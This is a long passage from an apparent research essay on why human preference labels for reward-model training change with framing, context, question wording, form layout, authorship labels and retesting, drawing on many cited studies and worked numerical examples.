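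A change of heading reverses the majority only if it moves $q$ across 0.47, where $P(A)$ is one half. If $q$ fell from 0.9 to 0.6, $P(A)$ would fall from 0.865 to 0.61. A would still be the majority label, so a developer who kept only that label would have no sign that the heading mattered.

The model assumes that each rater holds one reading at a time. The U-shaped scores for the passages about Rocky and Karen make this plausible for some texts, but a few readers noticed both meanings. If a fifth of raters noticed both readings of A and chose between the replies by tossing a coin, $P(A)$ would be 0.72 under the first heading and 0.38 under the second, so the majority preference would still flip.

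### Adding raters under the same heading

A developer who worries about noisy labels may ask five people instead of one and keep the majority choice. Under "Sensitive topics", most of the five independent raters choose A about 93% of the time. Under "Requests for an opinion", most choose B about 76% of the time. With 25 raters, these figures rise to more than 99% and about 93%. The extra raters make each label look more reliable, but the two labels still contradict each other, and a reward model trained on them would favor A in the first case and B in the second.

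This is consistent with Condorcet's 1785 result about voting, which assumes that voters are independent. He showed that if each voter is also more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. But voters can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists evidence, language, concepts and methods among the influences that voters commonly share. Such influences usually make people err together, and a heading that every rater sees is one of them.

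In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) study the case where the shared influence is the evidence in a trial. That evidence can be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Extra jurors help correct individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but they can't correct the evidence itself. As the jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually less than 1.

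The same limit applies to the two headings. Suppose users would prefer A, and the developer tosses a coin to choose the heading that all raters see. One rater gives the right label 57% of the time, and a majority of five gives it 58% of the time. With 25 raters the figure drops to 53%, and with a very large group it approaches 50%, the chance that the coin picks the heading that favors A. Beyond a certain point, extra raters make the label less likely to be right, because they remove the individual variation that sometimes led to the right label under the other heading.

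### Three explanations for an even split

Now suppose a heading makes the two readings equally likely, so $q$ is 0.5 and $P(A)$ is 0.525. The developer sees raters split almost evenly. At least three accounts would explain this:

- Persistent reading: each rater adopts a reading on first seeing the pair and returns to it whenever the pair comes back.
- Fresh reading: each rater adopts a reading anew every time, with the same 50% chance of either.
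- Weak preference: nobody has a distinct reading. Every rater finds the replies about equally good and chooses A with probability 0.525 each time.

We can't distinguish these three accounts by how often raters agree. Under each one, two different raters both choose A or both choose B with probability 0.525² + 0.475², or about 50%.

Within-rater agreement is more informative. If readings persist, a rater who finds A balanced gives the same label twice with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. A rater who finds it evasive does so with probability 0.10² + 0.90², or 0.82. The average is about 86%. Under the other two accounts, a rater's second choice is independent of the first, so within-rater agreement is also about 50%.

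Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this. With one forced choice per rater, a population in which everyone is uncertain can produce the same data as one that is permanently divided. Collecting more single labels can't distinguish the two, but having the same raters label the response again can. This is because the gap between how often two raters disagree and how often a rater disagrees with themselves depends only on differences between raters that persist from one occasion to the next. In the example, two raters disagree 50% of the time and a rater disagrees with themselves 14% of the time. The 36-point gap comes entirely from persistent readings, and it would be zero under the other two accounts.

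Even with repeated labels, a developer can't tell what persists. Saravanan and colleagues note that it could be a difference in values or in how people interpret the task. If half of the raters valued neutrality and the other half valued directness, their labels could exactly match those predicted by the persistent-reading account. When the form forces a choice, the developer also can't use repeated labels to distinguish a weak preference from no preference, and has to offer a tie or let raters abstain.

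These uncertainties matter because researchers sometimes use rates of agreement to infer why raters disagree. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) proposed that an item is subjective, with different but valid perspectives on it, when raters often disagree with each other but mostly agree with their own earlier labels. If raters often disagree with their own earlier labels too, they suggested, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the labels are poor. By this rule, the Kanye pair would count as subjective if each rater's reading persisted and as ambiguous if it didn't, even though the replies and their two possible readings would be the same.

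Abercrombie and colleagues tested their scheme by asking two researchers to mark items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The marks didn't explain the items' agreement rates, and the two researchers often marked the same item differently. The test was small, with 16 crowd workers and 50 items from each of four tasks, but it gives developers little reason to judge whether an item is ambiguous from its agreement rate alone.

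A single figure for within-rater agreement is also hard to interpret. In a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters chose the same response again three days later in 68% of comparisons, about halfway between the model's 50% and 86%. Half of the raters might have had persistent readings, but the same figure would result if raters had no distinct readings and chose the better response 80% of the time.

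### Opinions formed from whatever comes to mind

The fresh-reading account resembles an influential theory of opinion polls. Political scientists had long known that people's answers are unstable. In one survey that asked the same people the same questions six months apart, roughly half (between 45% and 55%) repeated their first answer, and guessing alone would have produced a match for about 30%. Answers also depended on earlier questions. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first been asked about American reporters in Russia.

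*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) explains both findings by proposing that, on most issues, most people have a collection of "considerations", or reasons for favoring one side or the other, rather than a ready-made opinion. When asked for their opinion, they average whichever considerations come to mind. This depends partly on chance, and considerations they have thought about recently are more likely to come up.

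A person who answers quickly may think of only one consideration. If 80% of their considerations favor the liberal side, they will give the liberal answer 80% of the time and sometimes contradict themselves without having changed their mind. This is like a rater who draws a reading at random each time, with $q = 0.8$. An earlier question that makes some considerations easier to recall corresponds to the heading.

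In one of Zaller and Feldman's interviews, a teacher strongly favored more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview. Across the survey, mixed remarks within one interview were almost useless for predicting whether a person's answer would change, though remarks from both interviews together predicted it better. A rater who sounds certain in one session may likewise choose differently in the next.

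Considerations differ somewhat from readings. A person can weigh several considerations at once, and the theory predicts steadier answers from people who do, whereas the model of the Kanye pair allows only one reading at a time. But Zaller and Feldman's own account is close to the two-reading model. They suspected that the teacher had seen the question through one idea, which blocked the other, and they suggested that how people interpret a question causes more instability than which reasons they recall.

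Ghafouri and colleagues apply the sampling theory to preference labels. They accept that if a rater chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference. They object to treating all variation this way, because some of it may depend on the wording or order of the items, which a reward model shouldn't learn. With the Kanye pair, for example, a reward model would learn a very slight preference for A when $q$ is 0.5, even though every rater in both reading accounts has a strong preference that depends on the reading.

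The survey evidence has limits. Zaller and Feldman relied on coders to classify what people said, and the coders disagreed in 10% to 15% of cases. They also acknowledged that people sometimes retrieve a stored judgement instead of forming a new one, although they knew of no evidence that this happens with opinions on policy. Zaller later wrote that the original model had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape. A rater with a stored judgement would behave more as the persistent-reading account predicts.

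### An experiment that would separate the accounts

An experimenter could distinguish the three accounts by showing each rater the pair twice, with either the same heading or a different one the second time. Let X be the heading that gives $q$ = 0.8 and Y the one that gives $q$ = 0.3. The experimenter randomly assigns each rater to one of four sequences (X then X, Y then Y, X then Y, or Y then X). Drug trials sometimes use the same four sequences when an earlier treatment might affect how patients respond to a later one.

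The first session tests whether the heading matters. Both reading accounts predict that 78% of raters will choose A under X and 36% under Y, while the weak-preference account predicts about 53% under both. The second session distinguishes persistent readings from fresh ones. The table shows the share of raters who choose A in the second session, with within-rater agreement in brackets.

| Headings, in order | Persistent reading | Fresh reading | Weak preference |
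|---|---|---|---|
| X, then X | 78% (89%) | 78% (66%) | 53% (50%) |
| X, then Y | 78% (89%) | 36% (42%) | 53% (50%) |
| Y, then X | 36% (85%) | 78% (42%) | 53% (50%) |
| Y, then Y | 36% (85%) | 36% (54%) | 53% (50%) |

If readings persist, the heading in the first session determines the choices in both sessions. If raters form a new reading each time, only the current heading matters. The groups whose heading changes are therefore the most useful for distinguishing the two accounts. For raters who see X and then Y, the accounts' predictions for the share choosing A differ by 42 percentage points. With 100 raters in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 points between two groups.

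Some raters might keep their first reading while others form a new one. If the raters split evenly, about 57% of those who saw X and then Y would choose A in the second session. The experimenter could use the observed share to estimate how many raters had kept their reading.

The experiment would also distinguish persistent readings from lasting differences in values. If raters differed only in their values, they would mostly repeat their choices, but the heading would not affect those choices in either session.

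A heading might also change what raters want from a reply without changing how they read it. For example, "Requests for an opinion" might lead them to value directness even if they still consider A balanced. Labels alone can't reveal this, so the experimenter should ask raters afterwards which reading they held. If the headings affect choices only by changing the reading, about 95% of the raters who found A balanced will choose it, whichever heading they saw. If the heading still changes the choices of people who report the same reading, it must also affect choices in some other way.

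The experimenter can't infer the reading from the label alone. Under heading Y, about one in five choices of A would come from raters who found A evasive but chose it anyway. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports something similar from a study in which people judged how one sentence relates to another and explained their answers. In about 13% of the items, people who gave the same label had understood the text differently.

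Raters could be asked about their readings with a method from Zaller and Feldman's survey. Immediately after some people answered, interviewers asked them what had gone through their minds. The direction of these remarks correlated with the answers at around 0.7 or higher. An advantage of this open question is that it doesn't suggest a second reading. But people may partly be justifying the choice they have just made, so a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the reading came first.

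Asking everyone the question in the first session could prompt raters to look for other readings and change their choices in the second. The experimenter could instead ask a random half of each group after the first label and everyone after the second, then check whether the early question affected later choices. Under the persistent-reading account, about 80% of raters who saw X first would report in the second session that A was balanced, whichever heading they now saw. Under the fresh-reading account, the figure would be 80% for those now seeing X and 30% for those now seeing Y.

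Raters might also repeat a label because they remember clicking it. Leaving a long gap between sessions and swapping the positions of the two responses would both reduce this risk. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used both precautions in pairwise comparisons and still reports high within-rater stability.

Existing research doesn't clearly favor either account of how raters read a response. Viewers of ambiguous figures often return to their earlier percept, which suggests persistence. But Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2017) summarize a few studies of political messages that showed people one frame and then another, and found that people mostly responded to the current frame unless repetition or something similar had reinforced the first. They add that the effect of the second frame can depend on whether the first was positive or negative. An experimenter would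 need to test both orders, because raters who first see A as evasive might hold on to that reading more firmly than those who first see it as balanced.

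## Experiments that change what raters are told or asked

Nobody appears to have run the crossed experiment on raters of chatbot replies, but several teams have tested parts of it by keeping the items the same and changing either what raters knew or the questions on the form. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a developer's situation, because its raters compared ordinary chatbot replies with and without information about the user.

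### Telling raters about the user

Malaviya and colleagues had an AI model sort 3,580 queries from five public datasets for comparing chatbots into overlapping categories. About 76% were open-ended, and 19% depended on opinions or values. Another category, queries that left out something essential, such as "What is the best team in the league?", made up 18%, while fewer than 2% had several possible meanings, like "What is a transformer?" Three AI models agreed in classifying 1,881 of the queries, just over half, as needing more context.

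The context was a set of follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up might be whether the user has hypertension, with the answer yes. AI models wrote both the questions and the answers. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

Malaviya and colleagues then collected 2,700 human ratings, with three raters for each pair of replies. Some raters saw only the query and the replies. Others also saw the context, although the models had written the replies without it. A third group saw replies that the models had written with the context. This group has to be left out when measuring the effect of showing raters the context, because it rated different replies.

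The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model won when the replies stayed the same. The remaining pairs were ties.

| Models compared | Human raters, no context | Human raters, context | AI judges, no context | AI judges, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.2 – 48.8 | 40.9 – 50.5 | 39.1 – 53.0 | 53.7 – 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | 58.8 – 37.5 | 45.9 – 36.5 | 47.4 – 47.1 | 44.9 – 54.6 |
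| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | 38.8 – 54.1 | 36.7 – 50.0 | 55.2 – 39.2 | 46.7 – 52.9 |

Human raters favored the same model in all three comparisons whether or not they saw the context, while the AI judges changed their favorite in all three. Malaviya and colleagues conclude that context can flip the ranking of two models, but for human raters this happened only when the models had seen the context too. GPT-4o and Gemma then overtook their rivals, but they may just have made better use of the extra information.

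The contrast between people and AI judges is less sharp than it looks. The AI judges rated Claude and Llama almost equally to begin with, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. The human results are based on few pairs. Malaviya and colleagues left out pairs on which the three raters reached no majority, and the percentages imply that between 80 and 93 of the 100 pairs remained in each condition. When raters had context, Claude's lead over Llama fell from 21 points to 9, and ties rose from 4% to 18%. These changes might be a real effect of the context or the result of chance, which could easily change a model's lead by ten points in a sample this small.

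Context can also change raters' labels on individual pairs without changing which model wins overall. If, out of 100 pairs, raters switched from GPT-4o to Gemini on ten and from Gemini to GPT-4o on ten others, the totals would stay the same but a fifth of the labels would change. Those changes would still matter for training.

It is hard to count the flips caused by context, because different people rated the pairs with and without it. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular reply. The majority of three raters will then choose it 78% of the time, and two separate groups of three will reach opposite majorities on about 34% of pairs even when the task is the same. To know how many flips the context caused, an experimenter would need two groups without context as well as one with it.

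Raters who saw the context agreed somewhat more. Malaviya and colleagues measured the average share of judgements that matched the majority for each pair, leaving out ties. This share rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points in the three comparisons, from starting levels between 66% and 71%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The AI judges' agreement rose by 8 to 11 points, significantly in all three comparisons. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges check each stated requirement systematically, which magnifies small differences between replies.

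Context may also have changed what raters paid attention to. Everyone wrote a short explanation of their choice, and an AI model classified each explanation as being about surface features, such as style and length, or about content. Surface reasons were 5 to 7 points less common when raters and AI judges had context. This is some evidence that context affects how people approach a reply and not only which reply they choose, though raters wrote their explanations after choosing.

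But the raters with context also had to mark whether each reply met each requirement in it, up to ten in all, before giving an overall preference. Filling in this checklist might have led them to choose the reply with more ticks without thinking much about anything else. Giving another group the same context without the checklist would show how much the checklist contributed. The models and AI judges all date from 2024, and current AI judges may respond to context differently.

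### Changing what "better" means

A rating form can ask a different question about the same user and replies. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple computer game in which a van drives around a grid. In one example, the van loses a point for every move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the rules, watched pairs of short drives and chose between them.

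"Better" has two natural meanings in this game. One van might pick up two coins while driving away from the destination, while another heads straight for it but hasn't arrived when the clip ends. The first van has scored more points so far, but the second has played better because it is closer to the 50 points. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the points scored in a clip its partial return, and the amount by which it falls short of the best possible play its regret. In their lottery example, winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a bad decision even for someone who wins.

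The experiments used several methods to try to push people toward one meaning or the other. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended meaning, first for a comparison group that was not pushed and then for the group that was.

| What the researchers did | Toward points so far | Toward best play |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each clip | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
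| Taught people to apply the rule | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Taught the rule in one game, then tested in another | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changed only the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Displaying a number had a large effect even though nobody told participants to use it. This experiment was also the biggest, with about 40 people in each group. The other experiments had only nine or ten people per group, each judging about 50 pairs.

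The training results are harder to interpret. People trained to count points then answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Some of the effect that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to training may therefore have come from the new question. Participants also rated their agreement with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for counting points and 6.3 for looking for the best play, yet both groups followed their rule about equally often. Clear instructions can evidently produce labels that conform to a standard the raters only half believe in, which is useful if the developer has chosen the standard well.

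The question-wording experiment is the most relevant to a rating form. Three groups had the same training and judged the same clips. The comparison group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant ten-point increase in the share of choices that favored the higher score. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference.

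One likely reason is that people already took "prefer" to mean something like good decision-making. Even with the neutral question, about 70% of their choices matched the better play and only 55% matched the higher score, so they learned little from the wording about decisions.

Wording can also have effects that its designers didn't intend. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the points scored and where the van ended up, including any luck along the way. The question didn't significantly move people in that direction, but it did significantly move them toward judging the quality of the decisions. The researchers had chosen their original wordings by voting on several candidates, so even careful designers can't be sure how raters will interpret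 a question.

A grid game differs from a chatbot reply in that its rules determine exactly how many points a drive earns and which move would have been best, whereas nobody can calculate how evasive a reply about Kanye is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the difference between their two meanings of "better" matters mainly for sequences of actions, and that the two largely coincide when a rater judges a single reply. The general finding still carries over: people who know the same rules and watch the same clips will choose differently when the question changes.

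### Scoring replies singly or choosing between them

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked raters about the "quality" of replies, deliberately left the term undefined, and varied the rating format. They took 720 conversations from Anthropic's public preference data, each with two possible replies. Thirty-three computer science students scored the replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose between them and marked how much better the preferred reply was. The same two students judged each item in both formats.

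If some items are ambiguous whatever the task, the same ones should be ambiguous in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev counted an item as ambiguous when the two students' answers were at least three points apart, which happened for about 10% of single scores and 13% of comparisons. The two sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical. Unrelated sets would have an overlap of perhaps 0.1 to 0.15, so more items were ambiguous in both formats than chance would produce. Very few were ambiguous under every condition tried, including scoring by AI models.

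An item can easily be ambiguous in one format and not in the other. Suppose both replies to the question about Kanye are neutral. When students score each reply separately, one who finds neutrality balanced might give it a 5, and one who finds it evasive might give it a 1. When they compare the two replies, their opinion of neutrality applies equally to both, so they may agree that the shorter one is better. But if one reply is neutral and the other gives a verdict, the students disagree again.

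The small overlap is also hard to reconcile with raters keeping the same reading of an item. If the same readings had determined both the scores and the choices, the same two students should have disagreed about the same items again, but mostly they didn't. They may have formed a new reading each time, or the format may have affected which features they noticed. Many of the large disagreements may also have been slips, and two raters per item are too few to tell a slip from a difference in reading.

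A student's direct choice between two replies matched the preference implied by that student's scores in 60% of cases. Only about 12% were reversals. In the remaining 28%, the student had a preference in one format and a tie in the other. A coarse scale explains some of those cases, since a student who gave both replies a 4 might still have slightly preferred one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset with both scores and choices for the same replies, raters consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

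Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't have the students repeat the task in the same format, so we don't know how many of the 12% would have reversed anyway. They also didn't find that either format was better. Students agreed with each other to a similar degree in both, contrary to the common view that comparing replies is easier than scoring them.

### When a changed label is a mistake

A rater's label can change with the context or the question and still be right. Suppose one reply to "Is coffee good for you?" describes antioxidants and mental alertness, while the other focuses on blood pressure. A rater may prefer the first reply for a healthy user and the second for a user with hypertension. Both labels are right because the user's health affects which reply is better. Likewise, someone may pick the van with more coins when asked about immediate outcomes and the other van when asked about decision-making.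 Both answers are sensible because the questions are different.

Other changes, such as swapping the left and right replies or splitting a form across two screens, have no bearing on which reply is better. A change in the preferred reply is clearly an error only when nothing but these details changed and the two replies are not equally good, because at least one of the labels must then be wrong.

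Relevant information can still produce a bad label if it is false. AI models invented the answers in Malaviya and colleagues' contexts, so a rater might be told that a user asking about coffee has hypertension when the real user was healthy. Even if the rater correctly chose the best reply for someone with hypertension, the false context could make the label wrong for the real user.

Some frames are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant to the rating. In the numerical model, the heading "Sensitive topics" led most raters to read the neutral Kanye reply as balanced. Raters should take the heading into account if users chose it, because it is then evidence of what they want, but should ignore it if software added it only to sort conversations into folders. Raters usually can't tell where the heading came from, so the developer has to decide whether to include it on the form.

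It is also unclear whether a shift in ratings caused by rewording is an error. Ghafouri and colleagues had 15 people score the harmfulness of two prompts, each in two wordings intended to mean the same thing. The average scores differed by 17.7 points out of 100, though the difference was statistically significant for only one prompt. Whether to count this as an error depends on how close the two wordings are in meaning.

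### Position, layout and order

The order of two replies should not affect which one a rater prefers, and it seems to have little effect on human raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a 5.1% difference in favor of the second reply, but stronger models may, by chance, have written more of the second replies. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data with randomly ordered replies, and people preferred the second reply almost exactly half the time. All three AI judges in that study favored the second reply, one of them in more than 60% of cases.

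An even split shows that raters don't favor one side overall, but individual labels could still flip in both directions when the replies are swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of replies in several languages, tested this more strictly by repeating a tenth of its comparisons with the two replies swapped. On average, the human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, and some of the changes were probably ordinary slips unrelated to position.

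The layout of the form has a clearer effect, at least on other kinds of text. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a form for labeling tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. All versions had the same definitions and covered the same 3,000 tweets. People labeled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech when they judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, and 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before going through them again for offensive language.

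The order of the two rounds also mattered. People found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when they looked for it in the first round and 54.4% when they looked for it in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made work in the second round poorer. They also note that the single screen needs the fewest clicks. A person in a hurry could tick one box there and move on, whereas a separate screen for each question forces them to consider it.

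Majority labels for hate speech agreed only moderately from one version of the form to another, scoring 0.48 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These scores exaggerate the effect of layout, because two groups using the same form would also have disagreed somewhat. Classifiers that Kern and colleagues trained on the five sets of labels agreed better, at 0.75 to 0.84, which suggests that a good part of the disagreement was random. The overall shares of hate speech are stronger evidence that layout matters, since random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contained stricter people.

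Kern and colleagues don't say which version was right. If each tweet has one correct label, they argue, the layout introduced errors. But if all five sets of labels are equally valid, the researchers who designed the forms unintentionally changed the meaning of "hate speech". The meaning of a vague word like "helpful" could change in the same way.

Earlier items can also affect the scores of later ones. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 240 people scored the same five items one after another, with two people seeing each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items received lower scores when they came late in the sequence, and the strongest received somewhat higher ones, probably because people scored cautiously at first in case something better or worse was still to come. Comparing pairs avoids part of this problem, because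 raters see both replies before choosing.

Raters occasionally notice that what they have just seen affects their ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes no experiment of its own on this effect, but reports that one annotator became more sensitive to objectivity after a run of very subjective texts and gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores. The paper also cites order effects in ratings of emotional intensity, product reviews and hate speech. Uninformed viewers of ambiguous figures showed the opposite effect, tending to see whichever version they had just studied. So after a run of evasive replies, a neutral reply might look balanced by comparison, or it might look like another evasion. An experimenter could test this by varying what raters see just before an ambiguous pair.

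Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend this idea from the last few items to weeks of work. They propose that raters who spend long periods with distressing material, under pressure and with little support, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This preference would mostly affect ratings of conversations about distress or loneliness, and raters working under the same conditions might share it.

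Suppose strained raters supply a fifth of the labels for a pair of replies, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting reply by 15 percentage points. The overall chance of choosing that reply then rises by 3 points (0.2 × 15), and adding raters from the same workforce won't reduce the increase. If raters would otherwise choose each reply half the time, the gap between the replies' Bradley–Terry scores grows from zero to about 0.12.

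These numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge they have no direct evidence from preference raters. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation, where people look at violent and abusive material all day. Strain might instead make raters careless, which would add noise without favoring comforting replies. The most direct test would compare the preferences of raters who have seen different amounts of distressing material, and only the companies that employ the raters have the records to run it.

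### Telling raters who wrote the text

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) found the largest effect of an irrelevant frame, in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. Online workers compared a text by a person with a text by an AI model. They judged which of two encyclopedia paragraphs was more readable, which of two summaries presented the relevant information more clearly, or which of two persuasive texts supported its argument better. Some workers saw correct labels, "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", while others saw the same pairs with the labels swapped. Another group saw the texts labelled only with numbers and guessed which one a person had written before choosing. The experiments produced 16,200 judgements.

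The table shows how often people preferred the text that a person had really written.

| Task | Numbers only | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

In all three tasks, swapping the labels reversed which text the majority preferred. Raters who had to guess which text was human-written did no better than chance on readability and persuasion, and only slightly better on summaries, so people weren't recognizing human writing and liking it better. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may distrust AI because it sometimes makes things up. That could matter for a persuasive text, but who wrote a paragraph doesn't affect how easy it is to read.

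If one text in each readability pair really is easier to read, reversed choices limit accuracy here too. The share of people preferring the human text differed by 33 percentage points between correct and swapped labels, so people picked the easier text at most about 83% of the time, averaged over the two conditions.

The experiment's design may explain part of the effect. The texts were close in quality, and the labels were the most obvious difference between them, so workers who wanted to finish quickly could have relied on the labels. Others may have assumed that the researchers showed the labels because they mattered. Both explanations also apply to paid rating work, where people are often in a hurry and have reason to think that everything on the form is there for a purpose.

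However, raters don't always believe authorship labels. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments in comments, some participants suspected that comments labeled as human came from an AI because they seemed too polished or generic. Others concluded that a person had written comments labeled as AI because they contained typos or emotional language. If a developer removes such labels, some raters may therefore still guess whether a person or an AI wrote the reply and judge it accordingly.

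## Whether raters repeat and recognise their own judgements

In framing experiments, labels change when researchers change the task. To work out how much of that change the frame caused, we also need to know how often labels change when the task stays the same. Public preference data rarely show this because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the same person hardly ever rates the same reply twice. The few studies that have repeated items give quite different figures.

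### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports the most direct retest. Its raters compared replies to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. One reply in each pair drew on personal information about the rater and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of the raters judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 pairs (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called that reply "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

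With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap of this size, although one would expect strong preferences to be steadier. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which raters had expressed a preference.

Some of the other 24 cases may have been answers of "about the same" rather than reversals. The form offered that option, and the researchers seem to have counted it in the second session as a failure to repeat. If so, someone who clicked at random in the second session would repeat the earlier preference only 40% of the time, because two of the five options favor each reply.

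Most of the conditions helped the raters be consistent. An AI model had picked pairs whose replies differed substantially, and the raters didn't have to guess who the user was or what they wanted. But a rater's needs could change in three days, and a rater who had since solved the problem might judge the advice with hindsight.

An older experiment, reported in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), used more repeated pairs. Fourteen students who knew German and English chose between machine translations of the same sentence. Of the 400 pairs, 100 appeared again in a different part of the task. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On average, alpha was 0.51 between a student's first and second choices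 and 0.24 between different students.

By Saravanan and colleagues' reasoning, the gap means that some differences between students lasted from one showing to the next. The students might have had stable readings of the original sentences, or stable opinions on whether clumsy English is worse than an inaccurate translation. They might also have remembered some of their earlier choices.

Carelessness or indecision explained some of the disagreement. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the five most self-consistent students, agreement between students rose to 0.39. These five still agreed with themselves much more, at 0.73, though selecting them for consistency inflates that figure.

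Another 16 students scored the translations one at a time on a five-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for each student's habit of scoring high or low and kept only the eight most consistent students, the gap almost disappeared, with agreement at 0.55 within students and 0.51 between them. The lasting differences in scores seem to have come mostly from how students used the scale. Scale use can't explain lasting differences in choices between two translations, because choosing doesn't involve a scale.

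Some raters repeat themselves much more reliably. In *PriorProof* (2026), a study of how novel the techniques in mathematical proofs are, each rater judged the same 12 pairs of proofs three times. Three of the four raters made the same choice on any two showings of a pair 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the rater. The researchers excluded the fourth after seeing the results, partly because that rater had spent about seven seconds on material that should have taken at least 90. They devised the consistency measure last and then made it the official criterion for exclusion, so the other three raters' high consistency is partly a result of the selection.

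The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* were also stable, but they scored how similar two responses were, not which was better. When they scored a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. That margin is generous, because two scores picked at random would fall within it about half the time. On a preference scale, a one-point move can also turn a slight preference into a tie. The same raters agreed much less with one another, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each rater may have had a steady idea of what "similar" means that the others didn't share.

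A single case from *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, is less encouraging. Raters predicted how other people had judged their own conversations with chatbots, and one rater's batch happened to include one of the rater's own. Weeks after making the original judgements, this rater correctly predicted 60% of their own choices between replies, compared with an average of 64% on the other people's conversations. One conversation can't establish a general rate, but having made the choices evidently gave this rater no advantage in predicting them.

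People can also contradict themselves within one session. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 people who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. Participants talked to four chatbots side by side, then ranked them and scored each conversation from 0 to 100. In 69% of trials, the chatbot they scored highest was also the one they ranked first, compared with 25% for guessing. Many answers changed with the format, as they did for the students whose scores and choices Dsouza and Kovatchev compared.

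The participants' general views looked much steadier. Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it. Agreeing with a statement is easier than reproducing it, so the 92% isn't comparable with the retest figures. Still, a rater could easily hold the same principles for two years and apply them differently to the same reply.

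### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the original PRISM data, the source of the neutral reply about Kanye, for very similar exchanges that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs. In 44 of these, the request, reply and chatbot were all identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

Because the researchers kept only scores that were far apart, the 44 cases can't show how often raters repeat a score. The paper also has two figures that look like rates, but they conflict. It classes 20% of 683 pairs of similar exchanges in PRISM as inconsistent in one table, and 55% of 43,933 pairs in another, though both tables use the same similarity threshold. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same request, which a rater ought to score differently.

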